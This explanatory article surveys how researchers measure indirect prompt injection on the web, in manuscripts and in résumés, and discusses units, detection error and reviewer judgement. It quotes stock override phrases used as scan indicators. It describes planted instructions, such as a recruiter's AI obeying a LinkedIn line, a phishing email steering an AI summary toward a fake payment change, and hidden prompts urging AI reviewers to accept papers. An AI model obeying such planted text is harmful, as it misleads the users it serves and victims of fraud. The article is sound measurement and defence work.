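# Measuring how common prompt injection is in the wild, and how the measurements go wrong

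## Prompt injection and the quantities one might count

Prompt injection is a way of steering an application built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, by placing text in its input that the model treats as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to the way developers build such applications. They join their own instructions and outside text into a single prompt and rely on the model to keep the two apart. An LLM cannot do this reliably, because it processes all of its input the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Developers solved it by marking such text as data, but David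 C doubts that LLMs will ever have an equally complete remedy. He also points out that an attacker can rephrase an injected instruction in endless ways, so anyone trying to count injections has no fixed signature to search for.

In direct prompt injection, a user types an attack into a chatbot, perhaps to get around its restrictions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in content, such as a web page, email or file, that an AI system reads while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and demonstrated such attacks against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker and the user were the same person. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, stresses that in the indirect case the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. The third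 party can leave the text on a web page for a system to retrieve, or send it by email. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) extends the definition to the tools an assistant uses and notes that an attack may need no input from the user.

In one harmless example, Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, added a line to his LinkedIn profile asking any LLM that read it to include a flan recipe in its message. According to NDTV, he then received a recruiter's message containing a job opportunity and a full flan recipe. The recruiter's system had used the profile as information for its task but followed one sentence in it as an instruction.

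Whether a count should include Mattis's line depends on the definition. David C, NIST and Gavish all write of attackers or malicious instructions, which excludes a prank. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a study of planted instructions on the public web, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) counted any text that functions as an instruction to an automated model or agent, whatever its author wanted. (An agent is an AI system that reads outside content and can act on it, for example by browsing, sending or buying.) Of their 15,387 finds, 4,093 served to protect personal data or copyrighted text, 3,096 served to unmask bots, and 13 tried to extract secrets or hidden system instructions. Some finds carried more than one label. The wider definition is more practical for measurement, since a reviewer can usually see that a sentence addresses a machine but can only guess at the motive.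 However, a total under that definition includes text that is not an attack.

### Planted, encountered, obeyed, harmful

Mattis planted an instruction. The recruiter's system encountered it by reading the text during a task, and then obeyed it. Harm would have been a fourth step, but nobody suffered any. Each step can be counted separately. The first is a count of texts, which exist whether or not any AI system reads them. The other three are counts of events, and a single text can produce thousands of them or none.

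Reports often treat one of these quantities as if it were another. In a 2026 post, Google's threat intelligence staff asked whether threat actors are "actually exploiting this vector today" and answered by searching archived web pages, a method that can only find planted text. SecurityWeek then described the work as an attempt to learn how far the vulnerabilities "are being exploited in the wild". Google's findings were milder than either phrase suggests. Most of the planted text consisted of pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search-engine promotion and attempts to keep bots away.

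How often models obey injected instructions has to be measured separately, and the result depends heavily on the test. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the instructions they had found, gave 13 models the pages containing them in four formats, and asked for summaries. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, about 1.6 per cent. The rate reached 8 per cent for small models reading plain text and fell to 0.2 per cent across all models reading the raw server response, partly because long inputs made some models fail before they produced anything usable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) uses a benchmark of attacks that had already succeeded in a public competition to hijack agents, most of them against the weaker models. Its success rates show how models hold up against selected, proven attacks, while the summarising test shows how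 they respond to an ordinary sample of the injections on the web. Neither measures how often deployed agents obey the injections they encounter.

Whether an obeyed injection causes harm depends on what the agent has permission to do, and often on what a person does next. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an example from the security company Barracuda, in which an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the AI summarising it to add a false urgent task about changing a supplier's payment details. An assistant that obeyed would have produced a misleading summary, but money would have moved only if an employee acted on it.

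An invented example shows how widely the four quantities can differ. Suppose that in one month one person plants an instruction on 10,000 obscure pages, and another plants one in a single review on a popular product page. Agents read the obscure pages 400 times in total and the product page 40,000 times. In both cases, agents obey the instruction in one of every 40 encounters, and somebody loses money in one of every ten cases where they obey.

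| Invented case | Planted | Encountered | Obeyed | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many obscure pages | 10,000 | 400 | 10 | 1 |
| One popular page | 1 | 40,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

A search of the web would make the first case look ten thousand times as large as the second, but the second does a hundred times as much harm. The models are equally likely to follow a planted instruction they read in either case, so the whole difference comes from which pages agents visit. This is a difference in encounter rate, which is how often an agent in use reads a planted instruction, per page read or per task.

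### Units and denominators

Even planted instructions alone can be counted in several ways. Khodayari and colleagues count 15,387 validated instances, 11,722 pages, 2,042 hosts and 363 templates. An instance is a match for an indicator, which is a phrase the scan searches for, and it is validated when review confirms that the text is an instruction aimed at an AI system. A host is a named server, such as a company's website. A template is a wording reused with small changes across many pages, and 54 of the templates cover 95 per cent of all instances.

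The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. One template in the data, which asks for a story on some topic, has 1,463 instances on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Another, which asks for a fixed string repeated without end, has 1,023 instances on 1,018 hosts. The first is more common by instances, but the second is about 500 times as common by hosts. Khodayari and colleagues recommend choosing the unit according to who wrote the text. When a site's operator puts an instruction in the HTTP headers (technical information that a server sends along with a page), one decision can cover thousands of pages, so the host is the sensible unit. On a job board, each posting may come from a different person, so the page is more informative.

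Security analysts would often most like to know the number of authors, but none of these units measures it. A template on 1,018 hosts could come from a thousand site owners who copied the same snippet, or from one hosting company's default setting. Email has the same problem, since one text sent to 10,000 mailboxes counts as 10,000 emails but only one template, and it may have a single author.

Laboratory counts have this problem too. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a comparison of two automated attack tools, one of which produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a model on each collection and then attacked it with methods absent from its training. In the worst case, attacks succeeded against the model trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and against the other in 11. The test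 was small, and the researchers chose tasks they knew to be weak spots, but the model trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think this is partly because the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so thousands of attacks gave the model few techniques to learn from.

Prevalence is the share of a stated population (pages, hosts, emails) that contains a planted instruction. Khodayari and colleagues examined part of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found planted instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about 8 in a million. They found them on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or between 11 and 12 in a million.

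The rest of their finds came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The researchers searched these for the indicators themselves, and such a search returns only matches, so these finds have no denominator. The paper's abstract nevertheless gives the combined total alongside the 1.2 billion pages, and a reader who divides all 2,042 hosts by 24.8 million gets 82 in a million, which is seven times too high. The researchers avoid this mistake by basing prevalence on Common Crawl alone.

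A percentage can mislead in the same way when its population is narrower than it sounds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* (2026) reports that the security company Ox Security found prompt injection and tool poisoning in 22 per cent of flagged MCP servers (programs that supply tools to AI agents). If Ox had flagged one server in a hundred, 22 per cent of those would be 0.22 per cent of all servers. The study's headline total of 542,207 components can't be used for the conversion, because it covers four kinds of software.

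Google reports that malicious finds rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026 but gives no totals, so the increase could be 32 pages or 32,000. Barracuda did not give the scale of the email campaign it described, so its report shows that such emails exist but not how common they are.

### Recall, precision and the false-positive rate

Any method that sorts content into "injection" and "harmless" makes two kinds of error. The table shows a hypothetical scan of one million pages, 100 of which actually contain a planted instruction.

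| | Really an injection | Really harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 999,810 (true negatives) | 999,850 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of real injections that the method finds, here 60 of 100, or 60 per cent. The false-negative rate is one minus recall, or 40 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real injections, here 60 of 150, or 40 per cent. The match with the false-negative rate is a coincidence. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the method flags, here 90 of 999,900, or about 0.009 per cent.

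The last two numbers are easy to confuse, and a vendor can quote the more flattering one. This scan wrongly flags fewer than one harmless page in 10,000, yet most of the pages it flags are harmless, because harmless pages far outnumber injections. Precision also depends on how common injections are among the pages scanned. If the same scan covered a million pages with only 10 real injections, it would flag 6 of them along with the same 90 or so harmless pages, for a precision of about 6 per cent, while its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same. In practice, 43 per cent of the raw indicator matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl remained after review.

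The three totals a reader might want are linked by a simple identity:

real injections = flagged items × precision ÷ recall

For the invented scan, this gives 150 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 100. Reviewers can estimate precision by inspecting the items the method flagged, but recall is harder to estimate because it depends on items nobody inspected.

Careful studies therefore call their result a lower bound, meaning that the true value is at least that high. In the example, reviewers who discard the 90 false positives are left with 60, which is a lower bound. The raw count of 150 is not, because it exceeds the true value. A lower bound also applies only to the quantity and population counted. Sixty planted pages do not imply sixty encounters, or even one. The prevalence in one archive is not a lower bound for the prevalence in email or on social media, where planted text could be rarer or more common.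 Khodayari and colleagues limit their claim to explicit, text-based injections on the public web.

### Three families of method

Researchers who scan web archives search stored pages for signs of prompt injection, so they find planted instructions only in pages the archive holds. Other researchers set traps, using either honeypots or canary documents. A honeypot is a decoy system that records attacks on it, so it shows attempts to reach an AI system. A canary document contains a harmless instruction, and researchers log each time a system carries it out, so it shows that some system read the text and obeyed it. Companies that count what their detectors flag rely on telemetry, the event records a product sends back to its maker. Their counts cover only their own customers' encounters, omit injections the detector misses, and include text it flags wrongly. These three methods capture little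 of the harm, and evidence of it comes mostly from investigations of individual incidents.

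## Scanning web archives for planted instructions

Researchers who scan a web archive search stored copies of pages, so they can cover more than a billion pages without visiting a live site. They choose which pages to search, draw up a list of indicators, match the list against the pages, review the matches, group the confirmed instances into templates, and count them by page or host. Each step affects the final number. Khodayari and colleagues describe every step in detail, and their study is also the source of the prevalence figures of about 8 pages and 11.5 hosts per million.

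### Choosing the pages

Common Crawl releases a snapshot of the public web roughly every month, and Google says each contains two to three billion pages. The files store the server's complete response to the crawler, including the HTTP headers, so researchers can search text that no browser would display. Khodayari and colleagues read about half of the October 2025 snapshot, which came to 1.2 billion pages, or roughly 200 tebibytes of uncompressed data. They split the files among 50 parallel workers, each taking every fiftieth file and stopping after 25 million pages. The collection took about four weeks.

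Each worker read its files in order until it reached its cap, so the researchers scanned roughly the front half of the file list, not a random sample of pages. Applying their rates to the whole snapshot assumes that Common Crawl spreads sites evenly among its files.

The archive also has gaps. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or ask crawlers to stay away, including most of LinkedIn, Facebook and X. Personal assistants often work on such sites. A hostile site could also use cloaking, serving planted instructions to AI agents and a harmless page to people or crawlers, so that the archive would contain only the harmless page.

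### Building the list of indicators

Khodayari and colleagues first collected phrases from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations of attacks. They then broke the phrases into parts and substituted common alternatives for each part, because people who plant instructions vary their wording. With four verbs, three ways of saying "previous" and three nouns, for example, a single pattern yields 36 phrases. They did this for several recurring patterns, including commands to override earlier instructions, adopt a new role and reveal confidential context. After removing duplicates, they had 3,963 indicators.

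Each indicator is a fixed string of characters, so the scan misses any instruction that contains none of them. The researchers name non-English text as one likely gap. A longer list of indicators would raise the count even if nothing on the web had changed, so scans of different months show a trend only if they use the same list.

### Matching thousands of phrases in one pass

Khodayari and colleagues searched for the 3,963 indicators with the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published in 1975. It finds every phrase on the list in a single reading of the text. The simplest program, which searches for one indicator at a time, would have to read the 200 tebibytes 3,963 times.

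The program merges all the phrases into one tree of characters before it reads any page. Each path from the root spells out a phrase, and phrases that begin alike share a path until they diverge. For example, "ignore previous instructions" and "ignore previous commands" share their first 16 characters, including the spaces.

The program then adds shortcuts between branches, which tell it where to continue when a partial match fails, so that it never has to reread a character. Suppose the list contains only "ignore previous instructions" and "previous commands", and a page contains the words "ignore previous commands". The program follows the first phrase as far as "ignore previous " and then meets a "c" where the phrase has an "i". But the "previous " it has just matched is also the beginning of the other phrase. A shortcut takes the program to the same point in that phrase, where it continues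 from the "c" and completes "previous commands".

The running time therefore grows with the amount of text and the number of matches, but hardly at all with the number of phrases. A longer list mainly uses more memory, which is why the researchers could expand their patterns into thousands of variants.

### Why no classifier read every page

A machine-learning classifier could in principle recognise wordings that no list contains. Khodayari and colleagues considered classifiers, as well as a method that uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is, but ruled both out because they would take too much computation for more than a billion pages. Their schedule of four weeks on 50 workers allowed about a tenth of a second per page, including the download.

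*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports running costs for one of its detectors, which gives GPT-5 the full text of a résumé and images of its pages. The detector took 24.8 seconds and cost 1.34 cents per résumé. At that rate, scanning 1.2 billion documents would cost about $16 million and take 50 parallel workers 19 years. The average response in the crawl is also much longer than the text of a résumé, at about 180 kilobytes.

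Small classifiers need far less computing time, so speed is less of an obstacle for them. PromptGuard, which was trained on a large collection of attacks, took 0.03 seconds per résumé in the same study. That would almost fit the schedule if web pages were as short as résumés. The bigger obstacle is the number of harmless pages. A classifier that wrongly flagged one page in a thousand would leave reviewers with 1.2 million false alarms, while fewer than 10,000 pages are known to contain an instruction. Khodayari and colleagues add that a detector built on an LLM may itself follow the instructions it reads.

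### From matches to rates

The search of Common Crawl returned 27,860 candidate matches on 20,350 pages and 999 hosts. Two reviewers sorted them using the matched phrase, its position on the page and 1,000 characters of surrounding text. They accepted every match in an HTTP header as real, and in total confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

Review removed about half of the matching pages and 71 per cent of the matching hosts, so the false matches were evidently spread over many sites. Many of them were in tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. Without the review, the scan would have overstated the page rate by a factor of 2.1 and the host rate by a factor of 3.5.

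In Common Crawl, about one page in 124,000 contains a planted instruction, and about one host in 87,000 has at least one such page. Khodayari and colleagues also recorded who supplied the text, and their counts give a separate rate for each group.

| Who supplied the text | Instances | Pages | Hosts | Pages per million | Hosts per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
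| Contributors such as employers posting jobs | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Users commenting or posting | 220 | 127 | 81 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| All | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 | 8.1 | 11.5 |

Users' comments and posts account for about 1 per cent of the pages but 28 per cent of the hosts. The page rate is therefore almost useless for estimating how often outsiders plant instructions on other people's sites.

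The page rate also depends heavily on a few sites that supply many of the pages. The template that asks for a story on some topic appears on 1,463 pages from just two hosts. At most about 200 of those pages can have come from Censys and Shodan, the search engines that supplied the remaining finds, given the totals for each, so at least 1,260 must come from Common Crawl. If the crawler had missed those two sites, the page rate would have fallen from 8 to 7 per million, while the host rate would have barely changed. The host rate is still subject to chance error, and if hosts were independent draws, 285 finds would be consistent with a rate of about 10 to 13 per million, before allowing for missed instructions or mistaken reviews.

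The researchers added Censys and Shodan because Common Crawl discovers pages through links, sitemaps and feeds, so it can miss servers that nobody links to. Censys and Shodan scan the internet by IP address, the number that identifies a connected machine. They contributed 3,312 confirmed instances on 1,757 further hosts. These instances widen the range of known examples, but the prevalence figure excludes them because they have no denominator.

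The two engines also cover a different part of the web. About three quarters of the instances they contributed are in HTTP headers, compared with 45 per cent of those from Common Crawl. Any percentage that Khodayari and colleagues give for the combined set therefore depends partly on how many instances each source supplied.

### Templates and the hosts behind them

To group near-identical instructions, the researchers lowercased the text, removed punctuation and replaced numbers and random strings with placeholders. They then compared the sets of meaningful words in each pair and put both instructions in the same template if the overlap exceeded 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, two instructions to write stories about different animals go in the same template because they differ in only one word.

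The most common of the 363 resulting templates, an instruction for the AI system to return random numbers, appears 3,504 times across 373 hosts. Another 144 templates appear only once.

A template can appear on many pages without being used by many sites. Of the ten templates found on the most pages, four each appear on only one host, with 548, 540, 458 and 359 pages. Together these four account for up to 16 per cent of all pages in the combined data, but they represent at most four site operators or platforms.

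The template with an instruction to repeat a fixed string without end appears on 1,018 hosts, half of all hosts in the combined data. Common Crawl contributed only 285 hosts, so at least 733 of the 1,018 must come from Censys or Shodan. The template has 1,023 instances, and a header named X-LLM has 1,022 instances on 1,017 hosts. These counts are so close that the header instances are probably instances of the template. A single default setting is therefore a more likely source than a thousand separate decisions, though the counts cannot prove it.

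Some of the uniformity also comes from the search. About 99 per cent of the instances try to replace the AI system's current task with another, and many of the search indicators describe that kind of override. The scan was therefore less likely to find instructions that work by gentle suggestion. The 54 templates cover 95 per cent of the instances found, but the full set of planted instructions on the web may be more varied.

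### Where the instructions sit

Khodayari and colleagues recorded the part of the server's response that contained each instruction. The figures cover all three sources.

| Location | Instances | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% | 1,648 |
| Ordinary page elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | 30% | 330 |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13% | 76 |
| Comments in the source code | 675 | 4% | 48 |
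| Page metadata | 221 | 1% | 68 |

Structured data consists of machine-readable descriptions that sites publish mainly for search engines. Metadata includes the page title and the text that messaging apps use for link previews. Browsers show none of these locations on the page itself except ordinary page elements, so the researchers classed 10,779 instances, or 70 per cent, as invisible by nature. Almost all the header instructions use invented field names, and one of them, X-AI, accounts for 6,535 instances.

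For the 4,608 instructions in ordinary page elements, the researchers loaded the pages in an automated browser in January 2026 and tested whether a person could see the text. They found that 2,703 were hidden and 236 were visible. They could not test the other 1,669, because the page did not load or the instruction had gone. Most often, the hidden text had low contrast with the background, was covered by another element, or sat outside the visible window. Together, these hidden instructions and those in locations that are always invisible make up 88 per cent of all instances.

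The count of 2,703 depends on what the researchers treated as hidden. They included text whose contrast ratio with the background was below 4.5, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for normal-size text, but many people can read text slightly below that level. The test for position may also have caught text that a visitor would reach by scrolling down. The 88 per cent therefore probably includes some instructions that a careful reader would notice, although the 70 per cent in headers, comments and similar places does not depend on these tests.

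An instruction's location also affects which systems read it. A crawler that processes the full response reads the page's headers, but an assistant that receives only the extracted text does not. An agent that works only from the visible page will miss at least the 70 per cent of instances that are inherently invisible.

Scans find planted instructions on a smaller share of the 10,000 most popular domains, and the finds cluster among domains ranked between 100,000 and one million. Job listing, web hosting and shopping sites have higher rates even at some of the more popular ranks.

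### How long they stay

Khodayari and colleagues also looked up the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. They retrieved copies made about three, six and twelve months before October 2025 and searched them with the same indicators.

| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Copies that already contained an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 8,600 (93.1%) |
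| 6 months | 8,896 | 6,877 (77.3%) |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 5,672 (65.8%) |

About 1,060 pages had no copy from a year earlier, and the researchers think most of these were new or short-lived. If none of them contained an instruction then, 59 per cent of all pages did, compared with 65.8 per cent in the table.

These figures give the age of instructions that were still online in October 2025. They do not show how long a typical instruction lasts, because the researchers started with those instructions and looked back in time. An instruction that went up in March and came down in September would not appear in the table. Any single snapshot also over-represents long-lived text, because an instruction that stays up for thirty days is ten times as likely to be online on a given day as one that stays up for three.

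The visibility test, which looked forward from the Common Crawl snapshot, found that 1,583 of the 4,608 instructions in ordinary page elements (34 per cent) had gone by January 2026, about three months later. Some sites had taken down job listings or changed their forms. Others may have shown the automated browser a different page, although the researchers tried to rule this out by reloading pages by hand. The two measurements also cover different sets, since the visibility test left out headers, which site operators have little reason to edit. Even so, the result suggests much faster turnover than the table does.

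### Google's three-stage scan

Google searched the same archive for popular signature phrases, but had Gemini, its own LLM, assess the matches before people reviewed them. Gemini classified the intent of each match and judged whether the text belonged to the page's narrative or looked out of place. Google used this sequence because most matches in its early experiments came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

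Running the phrase search before Gemini keeps the model affordable. In the Common Crawl data of Khodayari and colleagues, one page in 59,000 matched an indicator. At a similar rate, Gemini would have read about 40,000 pages from a snapshot of 2.4 billion. However, Gemini cannot recover anything the phrase search missed, and it may discard real instructions before a person sees them. Google does not report how many candidates entered or left each stage, so outsiders cannot estimate either loss.

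Google may also have searched a narrower range of material. Its post mentions the HTML source of pages and the plain text that Common Crawl extracts from it, but not the HTTP headers. If the team did not search the headers, it would have missed the kind of text that makes up 45 per cent of the Common Crawl instances in the other study. Google also had Gemini consider the author's intent when judging a match, whereas Khodayari and colleagues counted matches regardless of intent.

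Google measured the 32 per cent rise in malicious finds by repeating the scan on several snapshots. Khodayari and colleagues point out that, like Google's post, a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks on injections in its own internet data gives no prevalence estimate. Google has also seen prompt injections on social media but is keeping them for a separate study.

### Manuscripts

Unlike the web, a conference's accepted papers form a closed list, so researchers can search every paper, know the exact denominator, and use methods that would be far too slow for a billion pages.

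Interest in academic papers began in July 2025, when *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions in their manuscripts telling AI reviewers to recommend acceptance. Lin (2025) followed up in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* with keyword searches of arXiv, a repository where authors post papers, often before peer review. He found 18 papers with hidden instructions, one more than the original report. The same searches of four other repositories found none, and neither did a Google Scholar search for published papers. The 18 papers use only six distinct wordings, and seven contain an identical sentence, so Lin suspects that authors copied the text from one another.

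Lin's searches were more like the Censys and Shodan searches than the Common Crawl scan, because they returned matches without showing how many papers the search engine had covered. He calls his count "a lower bound, not an incidence estimate". Some later descriptions are less precise. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), for example, calls the work an audit that identified 18 preprints, which could suggest that someone checked the whole repository. Lin also notes that authors have most to gain from a hidden instruction while a paper is under review, and that they can remove it before posting the paper publicly.

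*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) searched a closed collection for hidden instructions: all 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a major machine-learning conference. The tool first looks for passages that resemble any of ten typical phrases, such as a request for a positive review. It then makes an image of that part of the page and reads the visible text with optical character recognition. Words that are in the file but missing from the image must be hidden. The scan took about 68 seconds per paper, or some 62 hours in all on a laptop. At that speed, scanning 1.2 billion web pages would take about 2,600 years.

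The tool flagged three papers, and all three were false alarms. Murray searched every accepted paper, so this result has no sampling error, and any hidden instructions still in those files are ones the tool missed. Yet Murray chose the collection because the conference's organisers had reported finding hidden instructions in accepted papers. Authors may have removed them from the versions Murray downloaded, which would fit Lin's warning. Finding none in the published papers is therefore weak evidence about the manuscripts that reviewers received.

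Murray also used web searches to gather 113 real documents with hidden instructions, 65 of them CVs. He searched for CVs specifically, which partly explains their large share, so the sample cannot show which kinds of document are most affected.

Scans of newer submissions can also pick up instructions that conference organisers planted. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the organisers of ICML 2026 put hidden instructions into every submitted paper to catch reviewers who were using AI against the rules, and identified hundreds of them. A scan of the files that reviewers received would have found a planted instruction in every paper, even if no author had written one. To count only authors' attempts at manipulation, researchers would need the files as the authors uploaded them, or would have to recognise the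 organisers' wording and remove it.

### Résumés

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest of these scans of closed collections. They obtained 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Of these, 83,277 came from a system that matches applicants to jobs (July 2024 to November 2025) and 113,405 from employers' applicant-tracking systems (July 2019 to December 2025).

Their detector for the full scan works in two stages, much like Google's. First, a set of rules checks each PDF for text that a person would not see because it is tiny, nearly the same colour as the background or leaves almost no mark on the page. Only about 2 per cent of résumés then go to an LLM, which reads the hidden excerpts and decides whether they are attempts to manipulate screening or accidents of formatting. The scan cost about $20 in model fees, whereas giving GPT-5 every page would have cost about $2,680.

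The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.03 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound because the detector may have missed some cases, but they did not manually review all 2,030. They inspected a sample and estimated that 86.1 per cent of flagged résumés were real attempts. Applying that share to both collections leaves about 1,750 résumés, or 0.9 per cent, which is a safer lower bound.

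The definition of prompt injection makes a much larger difference. Zhang and colleagues count both hidden instructions and "data injection", meaning hidden keywords, skills or experience with no instruction. Instructions account for only 9.5 per cent of the flagged résumés in the matching system and 4.3 per cent in the tracking systems, about 140 résumés in total, or 7 in 10,000. The other flagged résumés contain nothing that an AI system could take as a command, though they may well be attempts to cheat.

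Between late 2019 and the end of 2023, the detector flagged 0.6 to 0.8 per cent of résumés in each half-year. The researchers note that applicants were already hiding keywords to influence conventional software before LLM-based screening became common, which supports keeping hidden keywords separate from prompt injections.

Even the lower figure for résumés, 7 in 10,000, is nearly 90 times the rate for web pages. Résumés are a more likely place for planted instructions, since the writer knows that an automated system may read the document and stands to gain if it does. However, the résumé detector finds only hidden text, whatever its wording, while the Common Crawl scan finds only listed phrases, whether hidden or visible. The comparison therefore supports a large difference between the two populations, but not a precise ratio.

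The résumé study also shows how a finding can change when it is summarized. Its abstract reports a noticeable increase in prevalence over the past one to two years, and *ResumeShield* (2026), a later paper on defending résumé screening, repeats both the increase and the one per cent figure. In the tracking-system data, the share of flagged résumés jumped to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 but had fallen to 0.67 per cent by the second half of 2025, within the range of the years before the jump. In the matching system, the share fell from about 1.5 to about 1.0 per cent over a similar period. The estimated number of flagged résumés in that system still rose because it was receiving more résumés each month.

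## Deciding which matches are real attempts

Reviewers have to decide whether each indicator match addresses an AI system, and then whether its author meant harm. Two researchers with the same data could report totals that differ by a factor of 90, depending on how they judge harm.

### Why warnings look like attacks

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (2026), a post for the security company Forcepoint, points out that researchers detect injections with the same phrases they use to explain them. Besides articles and manuals, false matches come from GitHub discussion threads and the collections of attacks that companies keep for testing their own systems, according to *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers*, a trackr.live blog post written with AI tools and checked by a person.

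Most of the matches in Google's early searches were harmless text of this kind. Khodayari and colleagues rejected 57 per cent of their candidates from Common Crawl, but that figure understates the problem because they accepted all 5,408 matches in HTTP headers without reviewing them. They rejected 70 per cent of the other 22,452 candidates.

Sewani suggests asking whether the page hides the text, and whether the text gives an AI system an order or only quotes one as an example. Only the second question is part of the definition of a validated instance. Hiding is a useful clue, because a tutorial has no reason to hide its examples, but it is not decisive, since one of Sewani's ten instructions is in plain view, as are some of those that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed.

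Some pages contain both quoted examples and a real instruction to AI systems. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), a report by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes many malicious injections, and it opens with a directive telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands in it. A reviewer who dismissed the whole page as a security article would correctly exclude the examples but miss the directive. Similarly, trackr.live advises against exempting entire websites from a search, because GitHub and the sites of security companies also carry text by outsiders, some of which could be hostile.

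### How the reviewers sorted the matches

Khodayari and colleagues sampled the matches outside the headers to find recurring kinds of harmless text, labelled similar matches together, and opened representative pages in a browser. They gave priority to hidden text, then examined the remaining matches one at a time. Two people each reviewed a separate part of the data, and the team cross-checked 200 entries from each part.

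Labelling matches in groups saves a lot of work when a few templates make up most of the text, but it also copies any mistake to every member of the group. According to trackr.live, one host accounts for 2,180 of the 15,387 validated instances, so one wrong decision about that site could change the total by 14 per cent.

The cross-check would probably expose a mistake that large. If the 400 entries were drawn at random from the 22,452 candidates outside the headers, and the reviewers had mislabelled a group of 225 candidates, the sample would have about a 98% chance of including at least one of them. For a group of 20, the chance falls to about 30%.

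Khodayari and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers disagreed, so readers cannot tell how many candidates are in dispute. If the reviewers agreed on all of 400 random entries, the disagreement rate would probably be below 0.75 per cent, or fewer than about 170 candidates. If they disagreed on 20 of the 400, they would probably disagree on about 1,100 candidates, equal to a sixth of the 6,667 instances they accepted outside the headers. Agreement would also show only that the reviewers were consistent, since two people with the same mistaken idea of what counts will agree.

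### Accepting every header match

Khodayari and colleagues took any match in a header to be deliberate, because their indicators were very unlikely to appear there as part of a standard web protocol. trackr.live calls this plausible but notes that the largest group of instances was therefore checked least. It suggests that test servers, research systems and copied configurations could all put such strings in a header by accident.

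The evidence mostly favours the rule. People don't publish tutorials in HTTP headers, and 96 per cent of the header instances are in fields named X-AI or X-LLM, which suggests that they were meant for AI systems. But the paper calls the rule conservative, and a conservative lower bound would leave out doubtful cases, which this rule includes. The table shows how the totals would change if some or all of the header matches were wrong.

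| Instances | All header matches real | One in ten wrong | No header matches counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl only | 12,075 | 11,534 | 6,667 |
| All three sources | 15,387 | 14,598 | 7,500 |

A modest error rate would therefore have little effect on the number of instances, but it could change the number of hosts much more. Only 403 hosts have an instruction in the body of a page, and 13 have one in a site-wide file such as a sitemap. Without the header matches, the total would fall from 2,042 hosts to at most 416, a drop of about 80 per cent.

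Errors in judging headers would also tend to affect many hosts at once. The text in the X-LLM field probably comes from one default setting, and if it turned out to be left over from a test, half of all hosts could disappear from the data. Reviewers could check for this by reading one example of each template found in a header. The whole collection contains only 363 templates, so this would take at most 363 decisions and would cover more than half of the instances.

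The rule also affects the pass rate for the other two sources, Censys and Shodan. They supplied 3,346 snapshots, and trackr.live notes that nearly all of them passed validation. But about three quarters of the instances from these sources are in headers, so most passed automatically. The high pass rate is not evidence that searching those engines is more accurate than scanning an archive.

### What the instructions are for

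To sort the validated instances by purpose, Khodayari and colleagues used a small language model to group texts with similar meanings. Two researchers then labelled each group, giving a text more than one label if it seemed to have several aims. They again cross-checked 200 random entries from each reviewer's share and resolved disagreements by discussion, but did not report an agreement rate.

| Purpose | Instances | Hosts | How the researchers class it |
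|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Offensive |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 | Defensive |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Defensive |
| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 | Underspecified |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Offensive |
| Extracting secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 | Offensive |

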